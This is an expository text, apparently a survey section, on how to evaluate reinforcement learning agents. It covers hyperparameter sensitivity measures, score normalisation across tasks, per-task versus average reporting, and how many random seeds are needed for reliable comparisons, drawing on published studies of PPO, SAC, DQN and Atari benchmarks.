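A small search can also put the wrong agent ahead by chance. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) describes a way to measure this risk. The researchers trained two text classifiers at 100 random settings each, and the more complex one had the higher expected best score at every budget. They then drew 50,000 samples of 15 results from each set of 100, counted how often the simpler classifier came out ahead, and repeated this for samples of up to 30. Anyone with stored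 results from a large search can run this check without further training.

In *JumpStart*, each search had about 200 trials. On tasks with continuous actions, the best score made most of its gains within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the agents took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. So a budget large enough to find a good setting may be too small to rank the agents.

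The number of random draws needed to find a good setting depends on the share *p* of settings that are good. The probability that *n* draws all miss is $(1-p)^n$. With *p* = 5%, 59 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one good setting, because $0.95^{59}$ is about 4.8%. With *p* = 1%, the same chance requires 299 draws.

The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, but it usually affects *p*. For the agent that needs all five hyperparameters in the middle third of their ranges, *p* is 1/243, so it takes 727 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a setting that works. Fifty-nine draws will probably include a setting from the top 5% of any search space, but if the ranges are badly chosen, even those settings may perform poorly.

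### Putting tasks on one scale

Before averaging over tasks, researchers need to put the scores on a common scale. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, list PPO agents with average returns of 2,312 on HalfCheetah and 33 on Swimmer. Swimmer would have little effect on a plain average of the two.

If each score is divided by a reference agent's score, the average of these ratios can depend on which agent is the reference. Suppose one agent scores 10 and 100 on two tasks and another scores 100 and 10. With the second agent as the reference, the first has ratios of 0.1 and 10, which average 5.05. With the first as the reference, the second also averages 5.05, so each agent appears about five times as good as the other.

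Adkins and colleagues instead pool all the scores on a task, from every agent and setting, and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, $p_5$ and $p_{95}$. A score $x$ becomes

$$\frac{x - p_5}{p_{95} - p_5}$$

so most scores lie between 0 and 1. They prefer this to using the lowest and highest scores, which vary more from one experiment to the next. The scale still depends on the pool. Adding a very poor agent lowers $p_5$ and pushes everyone else's scores closer together.

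Jordan and colleagues replace each score with its performance percentile, the share of a reference agent's runs that it equals or beats. Agent B's scores (90, 90 and 85) each beat two of agent A's three (40, 100 and 30), so B's average percentile relative to A is 0.67. This average is the probability that a random run of B beats a random run of A, as *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, notes.

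The size of a win has no effect on a percentile. If A's best score had been 10,000 instead of 100, B's average percentile would still be 0.67, although A's mean would be far higher. Percentiles therefore protect the comparison from outliers and odd reward scales, but they also hide a rare setting that is far better than the others.

To avoid relying on one reference agent, Jordan and colleagues mix the score distributions of several, with weights set by the equilibrium of a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to get the highest average percentile, and the opponent picks the task and reference algorithm that minimise it. With these weights, an algorithm cannot gain from the benchmark containing many near-copies of a task. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* uses a simpler method that pools all runs on a task.

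The test covered 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs per algorithm and task, each at a randomly drawn setting. Two algorithms that use Parl2, a rule that sets the learning rate automatically, scored 0.46 and 0.44. A third algorithm with Parl2 scored 0.16, and no other scored above 0.10. PPO came last at 0.05, though its interval overlapped those of all but the top two. Nearly every algorithm could perform close to optimally when tuned well, so the differences came mainly from how often a random setting led to divergence. PPO's low rank reflects the sampling ranges and simple function approximators used in this test, and is weak evidence of how a tuned PPO agent with neural networks would perform.

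### Peak, sensitivity and transfer

With scores on a common scale, one can measure how much an agent depends on tuning for each task. In this example, an agent has three settings and two tasks:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Task 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The peak is the average of the best score on each task, here (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. It estimates what an agent can do if somebody tunes it separately for every task. The best single setting is setting 2, which averages 0.65. Adkins and colleagues define hyperparameter sensitivity as the difference between the two:

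$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\max_h x_{h,m} - \max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} x_{h,m}$$

where $x_{h,m}$ is the normalised score of setting $h$ on task $m$ and $M$ is the number of tasks. For this agent, Φ = 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25.

Sensitivity in this sense concerns differences between tasks. An agent that works at only one setting out of a thousand has Φ = 0 if that setting is the best one on every task. The agent is easy to use for someone who knows the setting, but a person drawing settings at random would almost always fail.

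Φ also depends on which tasks are in the set. Suppose a third task is added that is so easy that every setting scores 0.9 on it. The peak stays at 0.9, but the best single setting now averages 0.73, so Φ falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Adkins and colleagues warn that somebody could add easy tasks to make an algorithm look less sensitive, although normalising the scores offsets some of the effect. They add that the grid spacing and normalisation method also change the result.

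Noise inflates Φ too. Suppose 64 settings all have a true score of 0.8 on each of seven tasks, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best measured score on a task would average about 1.03. The setting with the best mean score would average about 0.89, because most of the random error cancels out over seven tasks. The measured Φ would be about 0.15, even though its true value is zero.

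Kleuker and colleagues tested transfer by giving each task the setting with the best average score on all the other tasks. In the example, task 1 gets setting 3, the best setting for task 2, and scores 0.2. Task 2 gets setting 1, the best setting for task 1, and also scores 0.2. The transfer score is therefore 0.2, far below the 0.65 of the best single setting.

The transfer score cannot exceed the best single setting's average score. The setting chosen for a left-out task does at least as well as the best single setting on the other tasks. If it also did better on the left-out task, its overall average would be higher than the best single setting's, which is impossible. Φ therefore understates the loss from applying a setting chosen on published tasks to a new one. With only two tasks, though, transfer is an extremely harsh test because each setting is chosen on a single other task.

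### Does normalisation make PPO easier to tune?

Many versions of PPO normalise quantities such as the advantages or the agent's observations. The usual argument is that this makes the learning rule respond similarly to rewards of different sizes, so that one setting works on more tasks. Adkins and colleagues used Φ to test this argument.

They compared plain PPO with six variants on five simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. Three variants normalised the advantages, two normalised the observations, and one compressed the targets of the value estimate. The researchers did not draw settings at random. They used a grid of five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 settings:

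| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.1, in steps of ten |
| Value learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.1, in steps of ten |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.001 to 10, in steps of ten |
| λ (how far credit spreads back) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |

The experiments covered every variant on every task with 200 seeds per setting, for a total of about 4.3 million runs of 3 million steps each. Each run was scored by AUC. With so many seeds, luck should add little to the peak score.

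No variant both raised the peak and reduced sensitivity (Φ). All three ways of normalising advantages raised the peak but also raised Φ. Compressing the value targets lowered the peak and may have slightly raised Φ, perhaps because rewards on these five tasks did not differ enough in size for compression to help. Normalising observations may have slightly reduced Φ, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell. Removing any one of the five tasks left the pattern mostly unchanged.

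Φ is the peak minus the average score of the best single setting, so a variant that raises the peak more than it raises Φ also raises that average. Normalising advantages within each small batch did this. The other two methods, which divide advantages by a running estimate of the spread of returns, raised Φ more than they raised the peak, so they help someone who tunes for every task but hurt someone who needs one setting for all five.

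Adkins and colleagues discarded settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs. For the remaining settings, they averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. The score of a setting that diverged in 9% of runs therefore ignored those runs, which may have made the setting look better than it is. The effect on the comparison depends on whether some variants diverge more often than others.

Two agents with the same Φ can differ in how hard they are to tune, since one may need careful tuning of one hyperparameter and the other of ten. Adkins and colleagues measure this with the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of hyperparameters one must tune for each task to reach 95% of peak performance while the others keep their values from the best single setting.

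For example, suppose an agent reaches a peak score of 0.90 when both its learning rate and its entropy coefficient are tuned for each task, so the target is 0.855. If tuning only the learning rate gives 0.87, the dimensionality is 1. If tuning only the learning rate gives 0.80 and tuning only the entropy coefficient gives 0.70, the dimensionality is 2.

For plain PPO, the most useful single hyperparameter to tune was λ, followed by the entropy coefficient and then the value learning rate. For the two methods that divide advantages by the spread of returns, the value learning rate came first. Some variants stopped improving after three hyperparameters were tuned, while others improved almost steadily up to all four. The ranking of the variants also depended on how many hyperparameters were tuned. When only a few were tuned, putting a lower limit on the divisor gave better results than having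 no limit, although both versions raised Φ by more than they raised the peak.

This measure suits a grid better than random draws because it requires settings that differ in only one hyperparameter, which random draws from continuous ranges almost never produce.

### Agents that are equally bad everywhere

An agent can have low sensitivity because it never does well. Steckelmacher and colleagues ran into this in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* when they compared their algorithm, BDPI, with five others on Lunar Lander. They evaluated more than 2,000 random settings per algorithm and scored each setting by its total reward over 800 episodes.

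Their measure takes random pairs of settings and averages the difference in score, giving more weight to pairs that lie close together:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{a,b} w(a,b)\,|\text{score}_a - \text{score}_b|}{\sum_{a,b} w(a,b)}, \qquad w(a,b) = \frac{1}{\text{distance between } a \text{ and } b}$$

A low *S* means that small changes in the hyperparameters have little effect on the score. *S* captures the local information that a sorted score curve loses. Computing it requires a distance between settings, so the result depends on how the researcher weighs a change in batch size against a change in the learning rate.

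| Algorithm | *S* (lower means less sensitive) |
|---|---|
| DQN with prioritised replay | 930 |
| BDPI | 1,167 |
| DQN | 1,326 |
| A2C | 2,369 |
| PPO | 2,452 |
| ACKTR | 5,815 |

By this measure, a version of DQN that replays surprising experiences more often is the most robust of the six algorithms. But the sorted score curves show that the DQN algorithms looked robust only because they performed about equally badly at every setting. More than 35% of BDPI's settings beat PPO's best setting, which was the best among the other algorithms.

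Φ has the same weakness. An agent that scores 0.1 at every setting on every task has a Φ of zero, and dividing Φ by the peak still gives zero. A report of sensitivity should therefore include a measure of performance, such as the peak or the performance profile.

The experiment may also overstate BDPI's lead. All the algorithms learned from one copy of the environment, though PPO, A2C and ACKTR often collect experience from many copies at once. Steckelmacher and colleagues chose this to avoid making the other algorithms look more sensitive, but they report that 16 copies greatly stabilise PPO and ACKTR. The limit of 800 episodes also favours algorithms that learn quickly from little experience, as BDPI does.

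### Five summaries of the same runs

Kleuker and colleagues applied several of these summaries to their roughly 27,000 runs on fourteen tasks, with hyperparameter ranges centred on a setting tuned for SAC. They scaled returns on each task so that 0 is the lowest achievable return and 1 is the 95th percentile of all runs.

The variant that did best, SAC-λ-R, trains its value estimates on sequences of stored steps, while SAC uses one step at a time. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, the summaries gave these results:

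| Summary | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance profile | Chance that a random setting works | SAC-λ-R ahead of all others at every threshold |
| Peak | Score after tuning for each task | SAC-λ-R first on five of seven tasks |
| Relative sensitivity, Φ divided by the peak | Share of the peak lost when one setting must serve every task | SAC-λ-R 0.138, SAC 0.175, PPO 0.379 |
| Transfer | Score on a task that played no part in the tuning | SAC-λ-R keeps about 75% of its peak, PPO less than half |
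| Expected best of *k* draws, with one setting for all tasks | Score after a small shared search | SAC-λ-R ahead at every budget |

They divide Φ by the peak because an agent with a low peak can lose only a little. If every score in the two-task example were halved, Φ would also halve, from 0.25 to 0.125, but the agent would lose the same 28% of its peak. SAC-λ-R and SAC had roughly the same Φ, so the lower ratio for SAC-λ-R (0.138 against 0.175) comes mostly from a higher peak, not a smaller absolute loss. The ratios suggest that its peak was about a quarter higher.

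With the best single setting for all the tasks, PPO keeps 62% of its peak and SAC-λ-R keeps 86%. Both figures are necessarily higher than the transfer results.

All five summaries favour SAC-λ-R on these tasks, which is much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Its relative sensitivity is far from PPO's, but close enough to SAC's that noise could explain the difference. Most of these tasks had only three seeds per setting, and in the example with 64 equally good settings, noise alone produced a relative sensitivity of 0.14.

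The different sampling ranges are a second reason for caution. Batch sizes were sampled from values between 64 and 2,048 for SAC, and between 1,024 and 4,096 for SAC-λ-R. Some of SAC's settings may therefore have scored worse because they used small batches that were outside SAC-λ-R's range. Kleuker and colleagues acknowledge that larger batches and a different update schedule may account for part of the gain.

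On the seven tasks with discrete actions, no variant clearly beat SAC on any of these measures. SAC and its three strongest variants each peaked close to 1.1 and lost 20% to 30% of that with one shared setting. PQN gained the most from extra hyperparameter draws, so a comparison at one draw would underrate it for someone who can try several.

The scale gives some tasks more weight in the peak. On Walker2d, a return of 4,465 counts as 1, and the best run reached 8,798, or 1.97. On CartPole, where many runs reach the maximum of 500, no agent can score above 1. An exceptional result on Walker2d can therefore raise an agent's average peak much more than a perfect result on CartPole.

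### What average rankings hide

In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Pablo Samuel Castro of Google DeepMind objects to average rankings in general. He compares DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games and finds that their ranking can change dramatically with the subset. Since the best hyperparameters also differ from game to game, he recommends focusing less on aggregate scores and more on analysing individual games.

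*JumpStart* measured how often this happens on 57 datasets with continuous actions. The researchers drew 2,000 random subsets of each size and checked whether the agent that won on all 57 also won on the subset:

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

The paper that introduced Decision Transformer, one of the agents in the study, used twelve continuous-control datasets. The researchers also searched through the subsets and found, for each of three agents, a small benchmark on which it came first by a clear margin. The overall winner, ACT, led on a group of maze tasks and a simulated kitchen, but other agents led on a second group of mazes and on robot-hand tasks.

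Readers can use results for each task to answer questions that they can't answer from an average. Castro's examples include which games a method improves, whether those games have something in common, whether earlier papers found gains on the same games, and whether the gains hold up when the hyperparameters change.

The PPO study shows what this adds. Adkins and colleagues list a setting for each task and variant, apparently the tuned one, with its average return over training:

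| Task | Plain PPO | PPO with advantages normalised in each batch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 39.0 | 37.0 | −5% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,312 | 2,369 | +2% |
| Hopper | 1,003 | 1,006 | +0.3% |
| Swimmer | 33.4 | 41.1 | +23% |
| Walker2d | 761 | 825 | +8% |

PPO with normalisation has a higher average peak than plain PPO, but most of the gain comes from Swimmer and Walker2d, and it does slightly worse on Ant. On Swimmer, the two listed settings differ in three of the four hyperparameters, so a researcher who added normalisation and kept plain PPO's values might have missed the gain. A useful next experiment would look for what Swimmer and Walker2d have in common, which a researcher who saw only the average would have no reason to do.

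Kleuker and colleagues also rank the agents on each task. Ranked by peak score, SAC-λ-R was fourth or better on all fourteen tasks. Ranked by the interquartile mean over settings, it fell to seventh on Mountain Car, so it can do well on that task, but not with a typical setting.

Per-task results are noisier than the average because each uses only a fraction of the data, and more tasks mean more chances for a false alarm. If two agents are equally good on all fourteen tasks and the researcher tests each task separately at the usual 5% level, there is a 51% chance of at least one "significant" difference. A person choosing an agent for a new task also needs some average, since none of the per-task results is about that task. Reporting the average with the per-task scores beside it helps with that choice and still shows how the agents differ by task, provided the researcher chose the set of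 tasks before seeing the results.

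## How many replicas a fixed setting needs

A gap between two agents' average scores may be due to chance, which in the fixed-setting design comes only from the seeds. The number of replicas needed depends mainly on the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores between seeds.

### The sample-size rule

A comparison of two agents can show a difference when they are equally good, which is a false alarm, or fail to detect a real difference, which is a miss. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, so they would miss a real difference of that size one time in five.

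Suppose that both agents' scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds, and that a researcher trains $n$ replicas of each. Each agent's average score has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If the agents are equally good, the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in only 5% of experiments, so the researcher calls a difference that large significant.

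Now suppose that the true difference is Δ. The observed differences scatter around Δ with the same standard error, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, Δ therefore has to sit 0.84 standard errors beyond the line:

$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of replicas per agent:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

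| True difference | Replicas per agent, by the rule | Replicas per agent, by the t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 6 |
| σ | 16 | 17 |
| σ/2 | 63 | 64 |
| σ/4 | 251 | 253 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of replicas needed. If success rates have a standard deviation σ of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points takes about 16, 44 and 98 replicas per agent. A t-test needs slightly more because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same scores, which calls for a multiplier above 1.96.

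Readers can also use the rule to decide which gaps in older tables deserve attention. In the experiments of Henderson and colleagues, PPO's drop on Hopper with the larger policy network was about 25 times the standard deviation between seeds, so a few replicas are enough to confirm it. DDPG's drop on the same task was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Confirming a real difference of that size would take about 270 replicas of each version, and Henderson and colleagues ran five.

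Five replicas per agent give 79% power to detect a difference of 2σ but only 29% for a difference of σ. Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With five replicas, an observed difference usually has to exceed about 1.46σ to be significant, so experiments that detect a true difference of σ will typically overstate it by half or more.

### The pilot estimate of σ is noisy too

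Nobody knows σ in advance, so the usual advice is to estimate it from a small pilot experiment. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) worked through an example with two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explored by adding noise to its actions and one that added noise to its network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990.

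The difference of 1,382 was not significant in the t-test (p = 0.1). The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between equally good agents, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Colas and colleagues then calculated that an experiment with five runs of each agent would miss a true difference of 1,382 about 51% of the time, and that ten runs of each would cut this to 19%. They ran ten of each, and the difference was 1,633 (p = 0.0037).

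Their calculation covered only a win by one named agent, which takes fewer runs to detect than a difference in either direction. The two-sided rule gives 12 runs for the same numbers. They also set Δ to the difference measured in the pilot, which is risky because that difference is as noisy as the pilot's σ. A safer choice for Δ is the smallest improvement that would matter in practice.

The estimate of σ can be badly off. The required number of replicas grows with σ², so if the estimate is off by some factor, the number of replicas is off by the square of that factor. The following figures assume normally distributed scores. About one pilot in six gives an estimate at least as low as the one shown.

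| Runs in the pilot | A low estimate of σ | Replicas planned, as a share of those needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60σ | 36% |
| 10 | 0.74σ | 55% |
| 20 | 0.83σ | 68% |

Colas and colleagues give an example in which a researcher needs 17 runs per agent to detect a difference of 0.9σ. An unlucky pilot of five runs would lead the researcher to plan only seven, which gives slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculated number. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, suggests a pilot of about ten. When an agent takes a day to train, even ten runs may be more than researchers can do in the main experiment, so many skip the pilot and guess how many runs they need.

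Adding seeds until the result becomes significant, instead of planning the number in advance, increases the risk of a false positive. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result raises that risk from 5% to about 14%.

### When identical agents look different

Henderson and colleagues showed that comparing averages of five runs can easily produce a false positive. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with the same hyperparameters, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave a p-value of 0.0016.

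That p-value probably exaggerates how unusual the gap was, because the points along a learning curve come from the same five runs and are correlated. Ten runs can also be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons based on five runs can be misleading, but it does not measure how often they are.

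Colas and colleagues compared "Algo1" and "Algo2" on HalfCheetah with five seeds each. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564. Both methods found a significant difference, even though the two algorithms were the same DDPG code.

They then took 42 runs of one DDPG agent, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and counted how often a test found a significant difference between them. Since all the runs came from the same agent, any such difference was a false alarm. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false alarm about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the two agents to have different spreads, was only slightly above 5%.

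The bootstrap works poorly with few runs because a few scores don't represent the full range of possible scores well. With three runs, a resample draws three scores with replacement and has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of picking the lowest score all three times. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetric around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it 25% of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains language-model agents with three seeds each, acknowledges that its bootstrap intervals are only approximate for this reason.

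With five runs per agent, two smaller errors remain. Resampling understates the spread by about 11%, and unlike the t multiplier, the method doesn't allow for the uncertainty in σ. For bell-shaped scores, the two errors together would produce false alarms about 12% of the time, close to what Colas and colleagues measured.

The follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), compared six tests on simulated scores with bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked distributions. The results led them to advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs, up from 20 in their 2018 paper. They also advised against using fewer than ten runs for the permutation test, which shuffles the labels showing which agent produced which score.

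No test was reliable in every case. Tests that compare ranks or medians did badly when one agent's scores were skewed and the other's were not, and more runs made this worse. These tests react to differences in the shape of the distributions as well as in their centres, and larger samples make differences in shape easier to detect. When a skewed distribution also had the larger spread, the other tests raised false alarms about 10% of the time, even with large samples.

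This advice partly conflicts with that of Patterson and colleagues, who recommend the bootstrap by default and a t-interval when the scores suit it. Their example uses 30 runs, which is enough under the 2018 limit but not the 2019 one. For a single task with fewer than 20 runs, the evidence favours Welch's t-test, with more caution if the scores look skewed.

The 2019 study also tested real agents. Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3, an improved version of DDPG, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and SAC's average was 0.93 standard deviations higher. They found that a test of the means needs 10 to 15 runs per agent to detect this difference with 80% power, somewhat fewer than the 19 given by the rule. With the usual five runs per agent, the textbook t-test would detect it only about a quarter of the time, even though most people would call the difference large.

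### Runs that either succeed or fail

The rule assumes that σ describes the scores well, which is doubtful when an agent's runs split into successes and failures. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve new reinforcement learning algorithms, reports this split on Mountain Car, where a run either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed with exactly −200. One evolved algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten seeds, eight of which succeeded.

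If the true failure rate is 20%, three seeds will include at least two failures about 10% of the time, so the first result was unlucky but plausible. With three seeds, the measured success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Ten seeds were enough in this case because the baseline failed on all ten, and a gap between zero and eight successes is hard to explain by chance.

Smaller gaps between success rates cost far more to detect. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two agents to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world of which they saw only a part. One had a network with memory and the other did not. Over 30 seeds each, the agent with memory succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the other in 58.9%, with standard deviations of 8 to 9 points between seeds. The numbers of seeds needed to detect various gaps, with both agents sharing the same seeds, were:

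| Measure | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation AUC | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Final success rate | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Yes/no verdict on whether the agent learned the task | 24 | 93 | 369 |

The separate-seed rule gives about 12 seeds for a 10-point gap in final success, so sharing seeds barely reduced the number needed here. The yes/no verdict needs many more seeds because it discards information and depends on a few noisy test episodes. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved networks with new random draws, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Running the test episodes three more times and averaging halved the seeds needed for the verdict at a 10-point gap, from 93 to 46. For final success, the number fell only from 11 to 9, since most of the variation came from real differences between trained agents.

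Estimating the gap on new maps to within 5 points would take 178 seeds with 64 test maps, compared with 21 for a fixed set of maps. Adding maps would help much more than adding seeds. The network with memory had a real 25-point advantage at first, but a memory-free network of about the same size came within 3.3 points of it once it received the current time step as an input. Most of the original advantage therefore came from the agent knowing how much time was left, and running 30 seeds could not have revealed this.

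### Averages over many tasks

Averaging over tasks makes a small consistent advantage easier to detect. Suppose one agent beats another by half a standard deviation on each of 26 games. Detecting this on a single game takes 63 replicas per agent. Random variation is independent across games and partly cancels, so the average over 26 games needs only 63/26 replicas per game, which rounds up to three. The total is 78 runs per agent, 15 more than for the single game, but the conclusion covers all 26 games.

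On most benchmarks, agents gain on some games and lose on others, and a few games can dominate the average. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend summarising such data with the interquartile mean (IQM) of the normalised scores pooled from an agent's $N$ runs on every task.

For example, suppose an agent has four runs on each of three tasks:

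| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

The mean is 1.24, which is higher than 11 of the 12 scores. The IQM drops the three lowest and three highest scores and averages the other six, which gives 0.58. If the 9.0 had been 1.1, the mean would have been 0.58 and the IQM would not have changed. The median of the three task averages, the usual summary on Atari, is 0.6. It depends only on task 2 and would stay the same if every run on task 1 scored zero.

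The interval around the IQM comes from a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task separately, draw $N$ scores with replacement from the agent's $N$ runs on that task.
2. Pool the draws from all the tasks and compute the IQM.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling runs within each task keeps every task equally represented, so the interval reflects variation between seeds rather than the choice of tasks. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the method uses 260 scores, so it needs far fewer runs per task than the bootstrap on a single task. Agarwal and colleagues checked this with 200 runs of DER, the Rainbow variant tuned for short training. The intervals were about right with ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three.

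Resampling small groups of runs understates the standard error, even when results are pooled across tasks. With three runs per task, it is understated by 18%, so for a plain average over many tasks the 95% interval would contain the true value only about 89% of the time. With ten runs per task, the interval would contain it about 94% of the time.

### Published comparisons under a second look

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each and drew smaller samples from the results to see what a typical paper would have reported.

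The median score varied so much that reliable conclusions took 50 to 100 runs per game. One test compared SPR, the strongest of the five algorithms, with a copy whose scores had been artificially raised. With the median, establishing a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and establishing a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed far fewer. The median is also biased with few runs. SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over another of the algorithms.

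Some of the disagreement between papers came from how they scored runs, not from seeds. The paper on CURL, one of the five algorithms, reported a kind of maximum score instead of the average at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result, although CURL's paper had presented CURL as the better algorithm. Reporting a maximum introduces selection bias, which extra runs do not reduce.

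They also reanalysed published runs on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the reanalysis found |
|---|---|
| Atari with 200 million frames, 55 games | The intervals of M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped heavily, although M-IQN had claimed a better median. So did those of C51 and a DQN that uses the Adam optimiser. |
| DeepMind Control Suite, 6 simulated robot tasks | Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had claimed to beat. |
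| Procgen, 16 video games whose levels change | Several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% probability of improvement. For one, UCB-DrAC against PLR, it was 40% to 50%. |

The Atari and DeepMind results show that the evidence for many claims was weak, though the claims may still be true. Two agents' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the agents is significant, and Agarwal and colleagues note that a proper test needs an interval for the difference itself.

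In the Procgen comparisons, the probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one agent beats a random run of the other on a randomly chosen task. If one agent is better by half a standard deviation on every task, this probability is only 64%, and a full standard deviation raises it to 76%. A value between 50% and 70% is therefore consistent with a real but modest improvement. The 40% to 50% result is much worse, because it suggests that the supposedly better agent loses at least as often as it wins.

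An agent that fails completely on a few games may have only a slightly lower IQM, because the IQM drops the lowest quarter of scores. *Position*, the paper on the limits of benchmarking, uses the plain mean because someone who wants an agent that works reliably on every task needs a summary that includes the worst scores.

### Three seeds against twenty

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of processor time, which explains why few people had measured the effect of extra seeds. Faster simulators have since made such tests much quicker to run. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn reward while keeping a safety cost, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest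 version of eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run.

Across tasks, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average on each side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed more slowly after that. With three seeds, the bands around the learning curves overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the algorithms was unclear.

The sharp early drop comes mostly from the formula for the interval. The factor $t/\sqrt n$ is 9.0 for two seeds, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five, 0.7 for ten and 0.5 for twenty, whatever the algorithm. The flattening after five seeds therefore does not mean that five are enough. An interval of 22% with five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the average. At that spread, the rule gives about 13 replicas per agent to detect a 20% difference and about 50 to detect a 10% difference.

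A narrow interval can also be a fluke. On Reacher Reach, where a two-jointed arm must reach a target, and Point Push, where a small robot pushes a block to a goal, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, but results varied more once the next 17 were added. A researcher who had run only three seeds could not have seen this. This is the same problem as with the noisy pilot, since the interval is calculated from a σ estimated from the same few runs.

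Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results, but the precision varied widely between tasks. The interval was about 5% on two navigation tasks, Point Goal and Point Circle, and about 30% on three harder ones, where some runs never learned a useful policy. On the hardest tasks, it was still around 30% with 20 seeds.

### Ranking many algorithms

Ranking a full list of agents takes more replicas than comparing two, because the number needed depends on the smallest gap in the list. Suppose eight agents are evenly spaced on one task, with the best 2σ above the worst. Neighbours then differ by 0.29σ. The eight agents also form 28 pairs, and testing each pair adds to the risk of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk at 5%, a researcher can test each pair at 5%/28. This raises the 1.96 in the rule to 3.12, which doubles the number of replicas. Separating any one pair of neighbours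 with 80% power then takes about 385 replicas per agent.

*Position* reaches similar numbers by experiment. It ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small tasks and treated the results as ground truth. It then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, to check how often the bootstrap intervals were wrong and whether they could separate the best algorithm from the others.

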